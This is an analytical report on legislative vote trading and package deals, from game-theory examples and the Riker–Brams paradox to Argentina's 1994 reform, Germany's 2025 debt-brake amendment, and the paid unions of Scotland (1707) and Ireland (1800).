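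Before bargaining starts, nobody knows who will be left out. If every member faces the same risk, a coalition of two gives each an expected gain of 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4, or about 0.7, which is less than the certain gain of 1 from including everyone. Once two members have formed a coalition, though, they would rather keep it small. *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, by Carrubba and Volden, models legislators who foresee this conflict when they choose the chamber's rules. Members vote on one another's measures in turn, over many sessions. A member whose measure has already passed is tempted to vote against the rest, and is deterred only by the risk of losing her own measures in later sessions. Carrubba and Volden find that coalitions will be just large enough to sustain cooperation, which can mean a bare majority, the whole chamber or anything between. So legislators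 may form an oversized majority to keep an ongoing bargain together, even without an outside buyer.

### Trades that hurt everyone

Buchanan and Tullock saw that logrolling could also waste money. In their chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, 100 farmers vote on repairs to local roads and share the cost through a tax. A farmer who wants his road repaired bargains with 50 others and counts his share of the tax for their repairs as part of the price. He ignores the cost to the 49 farmers outside his bargain, who also pay. Every farmer does the same, so the township spends more on each road than the people along it think worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a two-thirds rule would leave 33 outsiders to share the bill, and unanimity would leave none.

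In 1973 the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams gave a starker example, which Casella and Macé describe. Ruth, Simon and Tara now vote on six bills by majority rule.

| Bill | Ruth | Simon | Tara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| B | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| C | +2 | −4 | +3 |
| D | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| E | −4 | +3 | +2 |
| F | +2 | +3 | −4 |

Each bill has the support of two of the three members, so without trading all six pass and each member gains 2 in total. Then Simon agrees to vote against A, which Tara hates, and she agrees to vote against B, which he hates. Each gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4. Ruth liked both bills, so she loses 6 when they fail. Ruth and Simon then make the same kind of deal over C and D, and Ruth and Tara do so over E and F.

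| Total for each member | Ruth | Simon | Tara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After Simon and Tara trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After Ruth and Simon trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After Ruth and Tara trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six bills have failed, and everyone is worse off than at the start. Each member gained 2 from each of their two trades but lost 6 from the trade between the other two. Refusing to trade would not have helped Ruth, who would have finished at −4. The three could reverse their losses only by agreeing together to undo all the trades. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox also holds under a unanimity rule.

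Whoever writes the bills can do similar damage without any trading. Casella and Macé describe a scheme from Câmara and Eguia. Suppose a road is now worth only 3 to its owner and still costs each of the others 2. All three members would reject a bill for all three roads, because each would lose 1. The chair instead offers three bills, each paying for half of one member's road and half of another's. The two owners each gain 0.5 from their bill and outvote the third member. After all three bills pass, the committee has paid for all three roads and everyone has lost 1. In a chamber of three equal blocs, two blocs make exactly two-thirds, so the scheme would also work for a constitutional amendment that needs a two-thirds vote, but it would fail under a unanimity rule.

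Laboratory evidence on how often trading does harm is thin. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) cites a 1980 experiment in which McKelvey and Ordeshook observed inefficient trades. In *Trading Votes for Votes* (2017), Casella and Palfrey had five-person committees vote on two or three issues and let pairs of members exchange votes by computer. Members traded at least once in 96% of the groups. In every version of the game, at least two-thirds of the final distributions of votes were stable, meaning no pair could gain from a further exchange. The decisions were often the same as they would have been without trading, because people gathered votes on the issues they cared about most even when the extra votes didn't change the outcome.

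Trades in that experiment were binding, which is rare in a parliament. Casella and Macé also describe experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, in which members voted on issues in sequence and relied on one another to return favours. Cooperation was partial, and groups approved the early issues more often than the later ones, so a member who trades a vote now for a promised vote later risks not being repaid.

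### Why high thresholds invite packages

Whether Tara gets a road depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, Ruth and Simon can pass a package without Tara's vote, but under unanimity she can veto any package that makes her worse off. A higher threshold therefore protects people who would have lost out in a smaller coalition's bargain, and it forces the coalition to find out what they want.

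Tara could demand something unrelated to roads. She loses 4 from the other two roads, so she would accept a clinic, a court or a fishing law worth more than 4 to her. Ruth and Simon gain 3 each and will agree to her demand if they each lose less than 3 from it.

A legislator can demand much more for her vote than she would lose from the bill. In *The Bicameral Legislature*, Buchanan and Tullock consider a coalition that must carry two chambers. Some members count towards the majority in both, and because replacing one of them may take two new recruits, such a member could rationally hold out for about 1.9 times the standard payment. Under a two-thirds rule, coalition members can bargain in the same way because fewer groups remain outside to replace them. Each additional group adds its own item to the package, sometimes money for people who would lose from the reform, and the final text may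 contain clauses that would never have passed alone.

### Argentina's Olivos Pact

Argentina's constitution barred presidents from serving two consecutive terms. Carlos Menem, a Peronist elected in 1989, wanted to run again in 1995. Changing the constitution required two-thirds of the members of each house of Congress to declare a reform necessary, and an elected convention would then write it. The Senate approved a proposal in October 1993. In the Chamber of Deputies, the Peronists needed votes from the main opposition party, the Radical Civic Union, whose dominant figure was former president Raúl Alfonsín.

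Menem called a non-binding referendum on the reform for 21 November. Meanwhile, a bill in the Chamber would have required the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present, instead of two-thirds of all deputies, to pass the reform. Alfonsín had opposed re-election, but he feared that Menem would get it anyway without conceding anything. The two men met in secret and signed a pact at the presidential residence in Olivos on 14 November, and Menem dropped the referendum.

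Congress put the bargain into Law 24,309 that December. The law listed 13 linked changes, and the convention had to accept or reject all of them in a single vote.

| Change | Who wanted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One immediate re-election, with the term cut from six years to four | Menem | He won a second term in May 1995 |
| A third senator for each province, from the runner-up party | Radicals | Held, and in full effect from 2001 |
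| An elected mayor for Buenos Aires | Radicals | Held; a Radical, Fernando de la Rúa, won in 1996 |
| A second round in close presidential elections | Radicals | Held; first runoff in 2015 |
| Two-thirds of senators present to approve Supreme Court judges | Radicals | Held; the Senate rejected two nominees in April 2025 |
| A cabinet chief whom Congress can dismiss | Radicals | The post exists, but Congress dismissed nobody in its first 30 years |
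| A council to help select federal judges | Radicals | Started work in 1998; later governments fought over its membership |
| Limits on emergency decrees | Radicals | No regulating law until 2006, and a decree then stood unless both houses rejected it |

Menem's gain took effect at once, while several of the Radicals' gains needed further laws, which came late. Concessions that gave the opposition seats or elections it could win lasted better than those that relied on later legislation to restrain the president. The package also counted the term Menem was then serving as his first, and his supporters failed to overcome that clause when they sought a third term for him.

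Part of the bargain was not in the text. Menem had enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, and the parties agreed to change its membership. Two judges soon resigned. In this report's terms, the change was a side payment, though it benefited a party and its voters rather than enriching any individual.

The single vote made the exchange credible, because otherwise the Peronists could have secured the re-election clause and then opposed the third senator. It also left the convention's members little to decide, and Jaime de Nevares, a bishop elected to the convention, resigned in protest. The Supreme Court declined to rule on a challenge to the procedure because the convention had by then adopted it in its own rules. Radical voters disliked the deal, and the party's share of the vote fell from about 30% in October 1993 to about 20% in the convention election the following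 April.

### Germany's debt rules in 2025

Germany's constitution limits government borrowing with a rule called the debt brake. After the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz's conservatives (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) wanted to loosen it for defence and infrastructure. An amendment needs two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left Party would together have a blocking minority (Clean Energy Wire, *German parliament adopts reform to allow €500 bln new debt*, 2025). The CDU/CSU and SPD therefore brought the bill to the outgoing Bundestag, where they still needed the Greens' votes.

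The parties apparently reached a deal on Friday 14 March, four days before the vote, according to Das Parlament's *Pokern bis kurz vor Schluss* (2025). The text that passed, in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)* (2025), contains several things the Greens had asked for:

- A fund of up to €500 billion, exempt from the debt limits, may pay for climate neutrality by 2045 as well as infrastructure.
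- €100 billion of it goes to the Climate and Transformation Fund, the government's main source of money for the energy transition.
- The fund may pay only for investment on top of an appropriate level in the ordinary budget.
- The exemption for security spending above 1% of GDP covers civil protection, intelligence, computer security and aid to countries under unlawful attack, as well as the armed forces.

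State governments had their own reasons to agree. Another €100 billion of the fund was for their infrastructure, and the amendment let them collectively borrow up to 0.35% of GDP a year.

On 18 March the Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206 (first announced as 513 to 207), with 489 needed. The Bundestag's minutes list 112 Greens among the supporters, and without them the amendment would have fallen 89 votes short. One member each of the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens voted no. Three days later the Bundesrat approved it with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than required, according to Particle.news' *Germany Approves Constitutional Amendment for €500 Billion Investment Fund*. Saxony-Anhalt and Rhineland-Palatinate withheld their votes under pressure from the free-market FDP, a coalition partner in both states, according to the party's *Die Freien Demokraten bleiben standhaft*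 (2025).

The Greens had also wanted looser debt rules, so they gave up less than a party usually does in a logroll, and much of the deal was a compromise over how to spend the money. Some concessions bound the next government more firmly than others, depending on where the parties wrote them down. The €100 billion for the climate fund is in the constitution, but the constitution doesn't specify what the fund may pay for, and the new government soon used some of the fund's money to abolish a surcharge on gas customers. A resolution attached to the amendment called for legislation to modernise the debt brake by the end of 2025, but a resolution cannot bind a later parliament, and the deadline passed without a new law.

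### Rules against bundling

Many US states try to prevent packages like these when amendments go to the voters. A separate-vote rule requires a separate ballot question for each amendment. A single-subject rule confines each measure to one topic.

In 1996 about 59% of Oregon voters approved Measure 40, which combined rights for crime victims with changes to searches, bail, juries and verdicts. The state's Supreme Court struck down the whole measure in *Armatta v. Kitzhaber* (1998) under Oregon's separate-vote rule, because it made two or more changes to the constitution that were substantive and not closely related. The legislature then divided much of the content into seven amendments. In November 1999 voters passed four and rejected three, including one that would have allowed murder convictions by 11 of 12 jurors. The comparison is rough because the votes were three years apart and the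 campaigns were different, but it suggests that popular clauses had helped unpopular ones pass.

Single-subject rules often have gaps. Florida applies one to amendments proposed by citizens but not to those from its Constitution Revision Commission. In 2018 the commission combined a ban on offshore oil drilling with a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces, and about 69% of voters approved the package. State ballot rules also have no equivalent where a parliament decides alone. In a single 2026 act, Zimbabwe's legislators lengthened their own terms and ended the popular election of the president. Separate final votes would have shown how many members supported each change.

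The main objection is that requiring separate votes also prevents fair bargains. If Ruth and Simon had needed separate votes on the road and the school, whoever got their project first could have voted against the other, so a cautious partner would have refused the deal. Alfonsín would have faced the same risk in 1994. Drafters can reduce this risk by making each amendment take effect only if the others pass, though a court may treat linked amendments as a single amendment. A narrower rule could allow packages in general but require a separate vote on any clause that lengthens the terms or raises the pay of the people voting on it.

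A ban on package deals would not stop cash payments, and might make them more attractive, because a government that could no longer offer an opposition party a clause in the text would still need that party's votes. A private payment to the party's leader is also harder to campaign against than a clause that anyone can read.

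## Parliaments paid to abolish themselves: Scotland in 1707 and Ireland in 1800

To absorb the parliaments of Scotland and Ireland, London publicly wrote a package of generous terms into law and secretly sent money to the men managing the vote. Scotland's parliament agreed to its own abolition in 1707 and Ireland's in 1800, and each needed only an ordinary majority. Enough of the division lists and accounts survive to work out how many votes London lacked and what it paid to get them.

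### Scotland: ten votes short

Scotland and England had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. Queen Anne had no surviving children, and her English ministers feared that Scotland would choose a different successor and side with France, which was at war with England. A treaty drafted in 1706 would give the two countries one parliament. Scotland would send it 45 members of the Commons and 16 peers, so most of the 227 people who sat in Edinburgh would lose their places.

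The queen's ministry was the buyer, and it acted through the Duke of Queensberry, who represented her in the Scottish parliament. Macinnes (1989), in *Treaty of Union*, built a database of how each member voted in 30 divisions between November 1706 and January 1707. He counts 106 members in the Court party, which backed the government, 97 in a loose Opposition, and 27 in the Squadrone Volante. With all 230 members present, the Court needed 116 votes for a majority, ten more than it had.

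The Squadrone kept its intentions quiet until the session had begun. On 6 October 1706 the Duke of Hamilton, who led the Opposition, wrote to his mother that the Squadrone's members had declared "all as one man for the union". He said that one of them, Roxburghe, was to become a British duke, and that he did not know what the others would get. Scottish Archives for Schools' *Progress in Parliament* reproduces the letter.

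| Division | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| First article: the principle of union (4 November 1706) | 116 | 83 |
| Third article: a single parliament | 113 | 83 |
| Fourth article: free trade | 154 | 19 |
| The Equivalent, first vote | 121 | 50 |
| Salt tax, first vote | 92 | 93 |
| Ratification of the whole treaty (16 January 1707) | 110 | 67 |

The salt vote was the Court's only defeat. If all 27 members of the Squadrone were among the 116 who voted with the government on 4 November, the government had 89 other votes against 83. It could have won without them, but it would have lost by 110 to 89 if they had voted no.

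The ratification figures come from Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Union Achieved*, which also counts 46 members as absent or abstaining. Macinnes gives 89 votes against, probably by mistake, since the list of names published at the time has 69. That list, transcribed in Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Final Vote*, shows that the nobles approved the treaty by 42 to 19, the county members by 38 to 30 and the town members by 30 to 20.

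The government's margin grew from 33 to 43 between the first vote and the last, although it lost six supporters, because opponents stopped turning up to vote. Macinnes identifies 19 Jacobites, supporters of the exiled Stuart kings, who did not vote against ratification. According to ScotlandsPlaces' *The 1707 Union*, the Opposition had planned to walk out in protest and force a general election, but Hamilton wrecked the plan by insisting on a condition that Jacobites could not accept. He was deeply in debt, owned large estates in England and had dealt with France in ways that could have brought a treason charge, so he had reasons to take payment but also reasons to give in without it.

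### The Equivalent and the £20,000

England agreed to pay Scotland £398,085 10s, a total confirmed by Treasury accounts in British History Online's *Treasury Warrants*. The payment, known as the Equivalent, was officially compensation for Scottish taxpayers taking on a share of England's national debt. Over 58% of it, or more than £230,000, was meant for people who had lost money in a failed Scottish colony at Darien, in Panama, according to ScotlandsPlaces' *The 1707 Union*. Much of the rest went on overdue pay for soldiers and officials.

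The Equivalent was part of the treaty, so a Darien investor who sat in parliament would get his money if the treaty passed, even if he had voted no. Like Zimbabwe's longer terms, it lowered the outcome cost but not the voting cost. Many members of the Squadrone had lost money at Darien, and the government also promised them control of the compensation, which they could hardly expect if they opposed the treaty.

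The secret payments were much smaller. Before the session opened, the English treasury advanced £20,000, supposedly for arrears of salary, and the Earl of Glasgow, Scotland's deputy treasurer, distributed it. Queensberry took £12,325, though he had no vote. Macinnes is certain that Queensberry spent some of this on spies and *agents provocateurs*, and thinks he probably also made unrecorded payments to waverers. That left £7,675 for everyone else, or about £58 for each member of the Court and the Squadrone if shared equally. Some recipients were also suspected of claiming the same arrears again from the Equivalent.

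Most of the known recipients were already on the government's side. Macinnes concludes that the money did less to convert opponents than to keep the Court and Squadrone in line. Groseclose and Snyder's model predicts this kind of spending by a buyer worried about defections, although the Scottish Opposition had no comparable funds. It also had few offices to hand out, and Macinnes blames this for its difficulty staying united.

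England made threats as well. Unless the Scots settled the succession or opened talks on a union, its Alien Act of 1705 would have treated them as foreigners, putting their English property at risk, and shut out Scotland's main exports. The Scottish parliament let the queen choose its negotiators, on Hamilton's own proposal, but resolved that they should not start talks until England had dealt with the clauses it objected to, as a parliamentary history on Electric Scotland recounts. England repealed them before the talks began. By then the threat had achieved its purpose and England had given up almost nothing, though members with English estates knew that Westminster could pass such an act again.

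### Bribery, trade or conviction

In 1791 Robert Burns wrote that Scots had been "bought and sold for English gold". Historians who broadly agree point to the secret advance, the offices and the timing of the Squadrone's declaration. Fifteen of the 33 counties and 21 of the 67 royal burghs petitioned against the treaty, and no petitions supported it. Macinnes finds that no member noticeably changed his voting after his constituents petitioned, so fear of voters evidently did little to raise the price of members' votes.

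The economic explanation is that the treaty's terms won members over. Free trade with England and its colonies won 154 votes, 38 more than the principle of union, so it appealed to many members who disliked the rest of the treaty. Members who owned land in England, traded overseas or held Darien shares stood to gain from the treaty whether or not anyone paid them for their votes.

In *An expert guide to the Union of 1707*, Whatley (2014) argues that the politicians who led the drive for union acted from conviction. Most were Presbyterians who had suffered under the later Stuarts, some of them in exile, and they wanted a united Britain to keep out the Stuarts and Catholic France. Some had also championed the Darien colony, and they backed the treaty once England agreed to repay their losses and open its markets. Whatley accepts that promises of posts and faster payment of arrears made the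 votes more secure, and that there were veiled threats.

Macinnes comes closest to testing whether votes were bought. He finds that 39 members supported the union in more than 20 divisions and got no tangible inducement, so at least a sizeable minority did not need to be bought. The other members' motives are harder to judge, because a member who held office and voted yes may have sold his vote or may have got the office because he already agreed. Brown, Mann and Tanner, in *The Scottish Parliament*, find evidence of self-interest, corruption and English bullying, but also of a determined coalition that wanted to protect the Protestant religion and Scotland's economy.

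The three explanations overlap most for the Squadrone, whose members had lost money, believed in a Protestant succession and expected rewards. For them, the Equivalent may have been decisive and the £20,000 unnecessary. The evidence fits a government that started close to a majority and paid modestly to secure it, but fits poorly with the idea that London bought a parliament that was otherwise solidly opposed.

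### Ireland: from 104 votes to 158

Ireland's parliament in Dublin had a House of Lords and a Commons of 300 members, all Protestants. After a rebellion in 1798, the British prime minister, William Pitt, decided to merge it with Westminster, where Ireland would have 100 seats in the Commons. His agents were the lord lieutenant, Cornwallis, and the chief secretary, Castlereagh, who governed from Dublin Castle. Their under-secretary, Edward Cooke, thought the measure would have to be "written up, spoken up, intrigued up, drunk up, sung up and bribed up".

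The Irish Commons rejected the plan for union in January 1799 by 109 votes to 104, so three members changing sides would have saved it. The government had expected 160 to 170 votes if all its supporters attended, according to Library Ireland's *The Union (2)*. On 6 February 1800 the Commons voted for union by 158 to 115.

The government's vote had grown by 54 in a year, while its opponents' had grown by six. The government seems to have bought the support of absentees and newcomers but converted few committed opponents. On 27 February 1800 Castlereagh admitted there was little chance of winning over opposition members, who were "steady to each other", as the historian Patrick Geoghegan recounts in *“An Act of Power & Corruption”?* (History Ireland, 2000).

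Most Irish members sat for boroughs, and in many of these a landowner, or patron, chose both members. When a seat fell vacant, the Castle could buy it or encourage a friend to do so. By January 1800 there were some 50 new borough members, nearly all Castle nominees and many of them generals, according to *Last Session of the Irish Parliament*, an old nationalist history. Even if that count is too high, new members could account for much of the gain of 54.

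According to the same history, the Castle had added 27 peers to the House of Lords. A peerage cost the government almost nothing, rewarded a supporter and created a vote in the upper house. The Lords backed the bill by 50 votes to 25, according to Library Ireland's *The Union (1799-1800)*.

### Fifteen thousand pounds a borough

The first plan had offered borough owners nothing for seats that they regarded as property and could sell. After the defeat, the government agreed to pay them £15,000 in compensation for each abolished borough. Each borough had two members, so this came to £7,500 a seat. Library Ireland's older history gives £15,000 as the price of a single seat, but its total of £1,260,000 covers 84 boroughs at that rate. One owner received £52,000 and another £45,000.

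The money helped hesitant owners such as Sir Hercules Langrishe, who sat in the Commons himself. It also went to the Marquess of Downshire, who had fought the Union vigorously, so it was not a reward for voting yes. Whether it was fair compensation is a separate question. Like the Equivalent, it was payable only if the measure passed, but unlike the Equivalent, it went to a few people, most of whom controlled votes. A patron with three boroughs could direct six members and stood to receive £45,000, so the government could deal with him much as it would with a party leader. His nominees would lose their seats and get none of this money, so the government had to satisfy them with pensions and posts.

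The government made a separate offer to Catholics, who could not sit in parliament. Cornwallis warned that their opposition would guarantee defeat, and in November 1799 the cabinet authorised him to promise them full political rights if the Union depended on their support. Catholics delivered their side of this logroll first. The Union passed, but Pitt's ministry fell in 1801, chiefly over the Catholic question, and Catholics could not enter parliament until 1829.

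### The secret fund

For more than 150 years, historians argued about cash bribes without access to the crucial papers. The 19th-century historian W. E. H. Lecky thought the Irish parliament was corrupt but rejected the charge that secret service money was involved. In 1966, G. C. Bolton considered bribery minor compared with patronage, borough compensation and the Catholic question. The official secret service accounts, published in 1970, showed nothing illegal and seemed to settle the matter.

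There was a second set of accounts. The historian David Wilkinson, in a 1997 article in the journal *History*, used new evidence to trace an illegal flow of British secret service money to Ireland and the elaborate cover-up that followed. Geoghegan gives the amounts:

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 1799 | British secret service | £850 |
| January 1800 | British secret service | £10,000 |
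| February 1800 | British secret service | £10,000 |
| April 1800 | British secret service | £5,000 |
| May 1800 | British secret service | £5,000 |
| After the Union passed | Savings on the Irish civil list, diverted from the king | £18,000 |
| October 1801 | Union debts that Cooke asked London to pay | £14,800 |
| Total | | £63,650 |

The first five payments total £30,850. The Irish Times' *A history of Ireland in 100 objects* gives a slightly higher total, £32,336, and compares it with a legal limit of £5,000 for secret service spending within Ireland. The last row lists debts, and the secret service could pay only a small part of them. Officials destroyed most of the receipts, so there may have been other payments that nobody has found.

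The fund kept impatient supporters content until the Castle could find them a legal pension or post. It also paid printers and writers, and may have bought opposition pamphlets to destroy them. The Irish Times describes the money as "buying votes". The surviving papers don't establish that, though Castlereagh warned London that support would drain away if the money ran out.

Both purchases relied mainly on open payments. The Irish borough payments came to about 20 times the secret £63,650, and the Scottish Equivalent was, coincidentally, about 20 times the secret £20,000, although much of it went to people outside parliament. Geoghegan considers patronage, compensation, the Catholic question and the genuine arguments for union more important than the secret Irish fund, and Wilkinson does not claim that corruption was decisive.

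One problem in Dal Bó's model is whether a buyer who wants a single measure will pay once she has it. The Irish parliament no longer existed and could do nothing more for the Castle, yet ministers took the £18,000 with the king's approval, and Cooke warned in 1801 that delay in settling the remaining debts was "dangerous and discreditable". They were afraid of exposure. When George III recovered from an illness that had damaged his memory, he found the money missing and threatened to reveal everything, until Pitt persuaded him that he had authorised it himself. The Home Office then drew up false accounts. A seller therefore has some security for payment if revealing the deal would ruin the buyer.

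### The opposition's fund

The Irish government's opponents may also have been buying votes. They were rumoured to have raised £100,000, more than all the secret money Geoghegan can trace, and Lord Clare, the Lord Chancellor, accused opposition peers of bribery, according to Chapters of Dublin's *Hopes of Popular Dissent rejected*. The opposition also got two of its leading speakers, Henry Grattan and William Saurin, into vacant seats before the last session.

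To reverse the vote of 6 February, the opposition had to turn 22 of the 158, which would have made it 136 to 137. A fund of £100,000 would have paid each of them about £4,500. The owner of an abolished borough would receive £7,500 a seat if the Union passed, so an owner who thought his votes would decide the matter would have lost more than he gained by selling them to the opposition. One who thought the Union would pass anyway could have taken the bribe and collected the compensation too. This was safer the larger the government's majority looked, which may be one reason why Cornwallis complained in February 1800 of "languid friends".

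The opposition could offer members cash from its fund, but no peerages, pensions or army commissions. It was also unwilling to seek Catholic support, which might have put pressure on members from outside parliament. The government kept its majority to the end.

### What a two-thirds rule would have required

Each parliament could approve union by a simple majority of the votes cast. The table shows how many opponents would have had to switch sides to produce a two-thirds majority, assuming a full membership of 227 in Scotland and 300 in the Irish Commons.

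| Vote | For and against | Switches needed for two-thirds of those voting | Extra votes needed for two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, first article, 1706 | 116–83 | 17 | 36 |
| Scotland, ratification, 1707 | 110–67 | 8 | 42 |
| Ireland, 1799 | 104–109 | 38 | 96 |
| Ireland, 1800 | 158–115 | 24 | 42 |

Both unions would have failed a two-thirds rule on the votes actually cast. Scotland's came close under the looser version of the rule, with 62% of those voting. Its government could have closed the gap without converting any opponents by getting 24 of the 46 members who were absent or abstained to vote yes, for a result of 134 to 67. But some of those 46 were Jacobites who disliked the treaty, and they might have voted no if they had known that about a third of the chamber could block it.

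In Ireland, full attendance would still have left the government short of two-thirds in the Commons. If all 27 absent members had voted yes, it would have had 185 of 300 votes and still needed 15 of the opponents whom Castlereagh thought he could not convert. It might have replaced more members, as it had in 1799, but that would have taken time, and Geoghegan thinks that in practice it had only one more chance after the first defeat. The vote in the Lords, 50 to 25, was exactly two-thirds.

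A higher threshold would also have helped the opposition. Under a two-thirds rule, if the government had led by 182 votes to 91, the opposition would have needed to win over only one member. It could have offered him its whole £100,000 instead of dividing it among 22.

These estimates hold everything else fixed, but a government that knew it needed two-thirds would have offered more from the start. It would have had to win the extra votes from its firmest opponents, who had already turned down what was on offer. Requiring only an ordinary majority made the Scottish union cheap to pass, but also easy to undo. In 1713 a motion at Westminster to end it failed by four votes, according to Scottish Archives for Schools' *Reaction and Aftermath to the Union*.

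## Telling compensation from bribery

In 1800, a supporter of the Irish Union could describe the £15,000 paid for each abolished borough as compensation, and an opponent could describe it as a bribe, without either getting the facts wrong. They would have disagreed about which payments make an agreement fair and which corrupt it.

### The case for paying the losers

In a classic argument from 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell held that nobody should pay more tax for a public service than it was worth to him. He therefore wanted parliament to vote on each new expense together with the taxes to fund it, and to approve it only if everyone agreed. If a service is worth more than it costs, he argued, there is always in theory a way to divide the cost that leaves every party better off. If parliament could not find one, he took that as proof that the service was not worth its cost (Thomas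 2023, *Knut Wicksell*).

Buchanan and Tullock add payments to the argument in *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their 1962 book, with the example of a factory whose smoke damages the houses around it. Suppose the damage comes to 100 and a filter would cost the factory 60. If the neighbours pay the factory 80 to install one, both sides end up 20 better off. If the filter cost 150, no payment could satisfy both. For Buchanan and Tullock, asking whether everyone would agree is the same as asking whether the winners could compensate the losers.

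The argument has four steps:

1. A reform brings more gain than loss, measured by what people would pay to have it or avoid it.
2. The winners can therefore pay the losers more than they lose and still come out ahead.
3. People who come out ahead will agree.
4. So a worthwhile reform can win everyone's agreement, and everyone's agreement shows that a reform is worthwhile.

In *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, Buchanan and Tullock ask what happens under other voting rules. Suppose Ruth, Simon and Tara receive a grant for road repairs. The grant would be worth 10 to Ruth if it were all spent on her road, 5 to Simon if it were all spent on his, and 1 to Tara if it were all spent on hers.

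| Who decides | Road repaired | Ruth | Simon | Tara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon alone, without payments | Simon's | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Simon alone, and Ruth pays him 7 | Ruth's | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| All three, and Ruth pays the others 3.33 each | Ruth's | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

With payments, the money goes to the most valuable road even when one person decides. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that openly buying and selling votes may leave everyone better off, a result they call paradoxical. But if the three had raised the money through a tax of 2 each, Tara would end the second row at −2. Only a unanimity rule would force Ruth and Simon to compensate her, since they are already two-thirds of the group.

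The argument also assumes that everyone who could lose has a say. Wicksell expected proportional representation to produce a parliament that resembled the Swedish population in miniature, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*. The Irish parliament of 1800 had no Catholic members, so even a unanimous vote there would have shown little about whether most of the country stood to lose.

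Holdouts are a second difficulty. Suppose a reform is worth 1,000 to the winners and costs ten small groups 60 each. If each group has a veto and demands 110, the winners would have to pay 1,100, and a worthwhile reform fails. Wicksell recognized this problem and settled for majorities of about three-quarters to seven-eighths, and Buchanan and Tullock accept lower thresholds for ordinary decisions because bargaining takes time and effort. Under these lower thresholds, the winners can leave out a group that asks too much, but they can also leave out one that asks only for what it would lose.

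The argument is weakest when legislators sell something that belongs to their voters. Suppose a reform would cost 50,000 people in a district 20 each, a million in total, and would cost their legislator 5,000. A payment of 6,000 would win his vote, even if the buyer values the reform at far less than a million. Fear of his voters should raise his price, but only if they will find out and he wants their votes again.

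The third and fourth steps fail under Dal Bó's offer even when members vote on their own property, because the three neighbours all agreed to a sale that left them worse off.

### Two payments for ending slavery

The Senate passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, in April 1864, but the House fell short of two-thirds two months later. President Abraham Lincoln tried again that winter, before the newly elected House took office. His administration offered government jobs, including a diplomatic post in Denmark, to Democrats who had just lost their seats, as Christopher Klein writes for History.com. It was also willing to settle for abstentions, which lowered the number of votes needed.

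On 31 January 1865 the House voted 112 to 57 to reconsider the Thirteenth Amendment, according to an eyewitness account in Minnesota State's *Adoption of the Thirteenth Amendment (1865)*. Reconsidering it took only a simple majority, but passing it took two thirds, and the same tally would have been one vote short. The amendment then passed by 119 to 56, two votes more than it needed, according to the Lincoln Memorial Shrine, a museum in California.

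The historian Robert Horowitz, quoted in Abraham Lincoln's Classroom's *Thirteenth Amendment*, credits six votes to a lobby that worked for Secretary of State William Seward. If those six members would otherwise have voted no, the vote would have been 113 to 62, four votes short of two-thirds, and the lobby was decisive. If they would otherwise have stayed at home, the amendment would still have passed, 113 to 56, with no votes to spare.

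A railway company also proposed a logroll. According to the website Mr. Lincoln and Freedom, Ohio congressman James Ashley reported that the Camden & Amboy Railroad would get New Jersey's Democrats to vote yes or stay away if he helped to delay a rival railway's bill. Senator Charles Sumner was sponsoring that bill, and Horowitz found no direct evidence that he joined in the manoeuvres. One New Jersey Democrat, who was ill, did miss the vote, and an Ohio colleague apparently helped to keep him at home.

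Britain wrote its payment into the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. Owners in the West Indies received £20 million, equal to 40% of that year's government spending, and the people they had enslaved received nothing (Baker 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). The Act also required adults to work unpaid for their former owners, as "apprentices", for up to six years, though this system ended in 1838. Both terms were concessions to the West India Interest, a lobby whose members in Parliament included many plantation owners.

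### Who receives the money

A payment looks like compensation if it goes to people who lose from the reform, and like a bribe if it goes to people who vote on it. By this test, the jobs offered in 1865 for votes on the Thirteenth Amendment were bribes, because the slave owners, who stood to lose, got none of them. Longer terms for legislators are also bribes, because the members gain extra years in office while voters lose an early chance to remove them.

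The test works badly when the people who lose also vote. An Irish borough owner lost something he could have sold, and he also controlled two votes. Some of the British legislators who voted on the £20 million owned slaves. One way to separate the roles is to ask whether somebody with the same loss and no vote would have received the same payment. In 1833 they would have. The government made over 40,000 separate awards, according to a history text from the education group Achieving the Dream, so most recipients can't have been legislators. In Ireland nobody had the same loss without a vote, because owning a borough meant controlling its seats.

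Legislators can also lose from a reform. If it abolishes a chamber, its members lose their salaries, and severance pay for all of them would compensate them for that loss.

### What bondholders may accept

Companies that issue bonds face a similar problem. Bond terms often let a large majority of bondholders change them for everyone, so a company in trouble needs a supermajority and may be willing to pay for it.

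In the 1912 case *Goodfellow v Nelson Line*, a company openly wrote special terms for one large bondholder into its proposal. The judge saw no bribery, but said that a secret bargain might have been corrupt. In a 1927 Canadian case, the *British American Nickel* company won its three-quarters majority only because it had promised one large holder a block of shares without telling the others. On appeal, the Privy Council in London held that the vote did not bind the minority.

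The Court of Appeal went further in 2013. Imcopa, a Brazilian group, had offered holders $25.94 for every $1,000 of their notes if they voted to change the interest and repayment terms and the change passed. Anyone who voted no or did not vote got nothing. The change needed 75% of the votes, with holders of at least 75% of the notes taking part. Holders of over 88% voted, more than 98% of them in favour. Two investors with $1.2 million of notes, who missed out on $31,128, argued that the payments were bribes.

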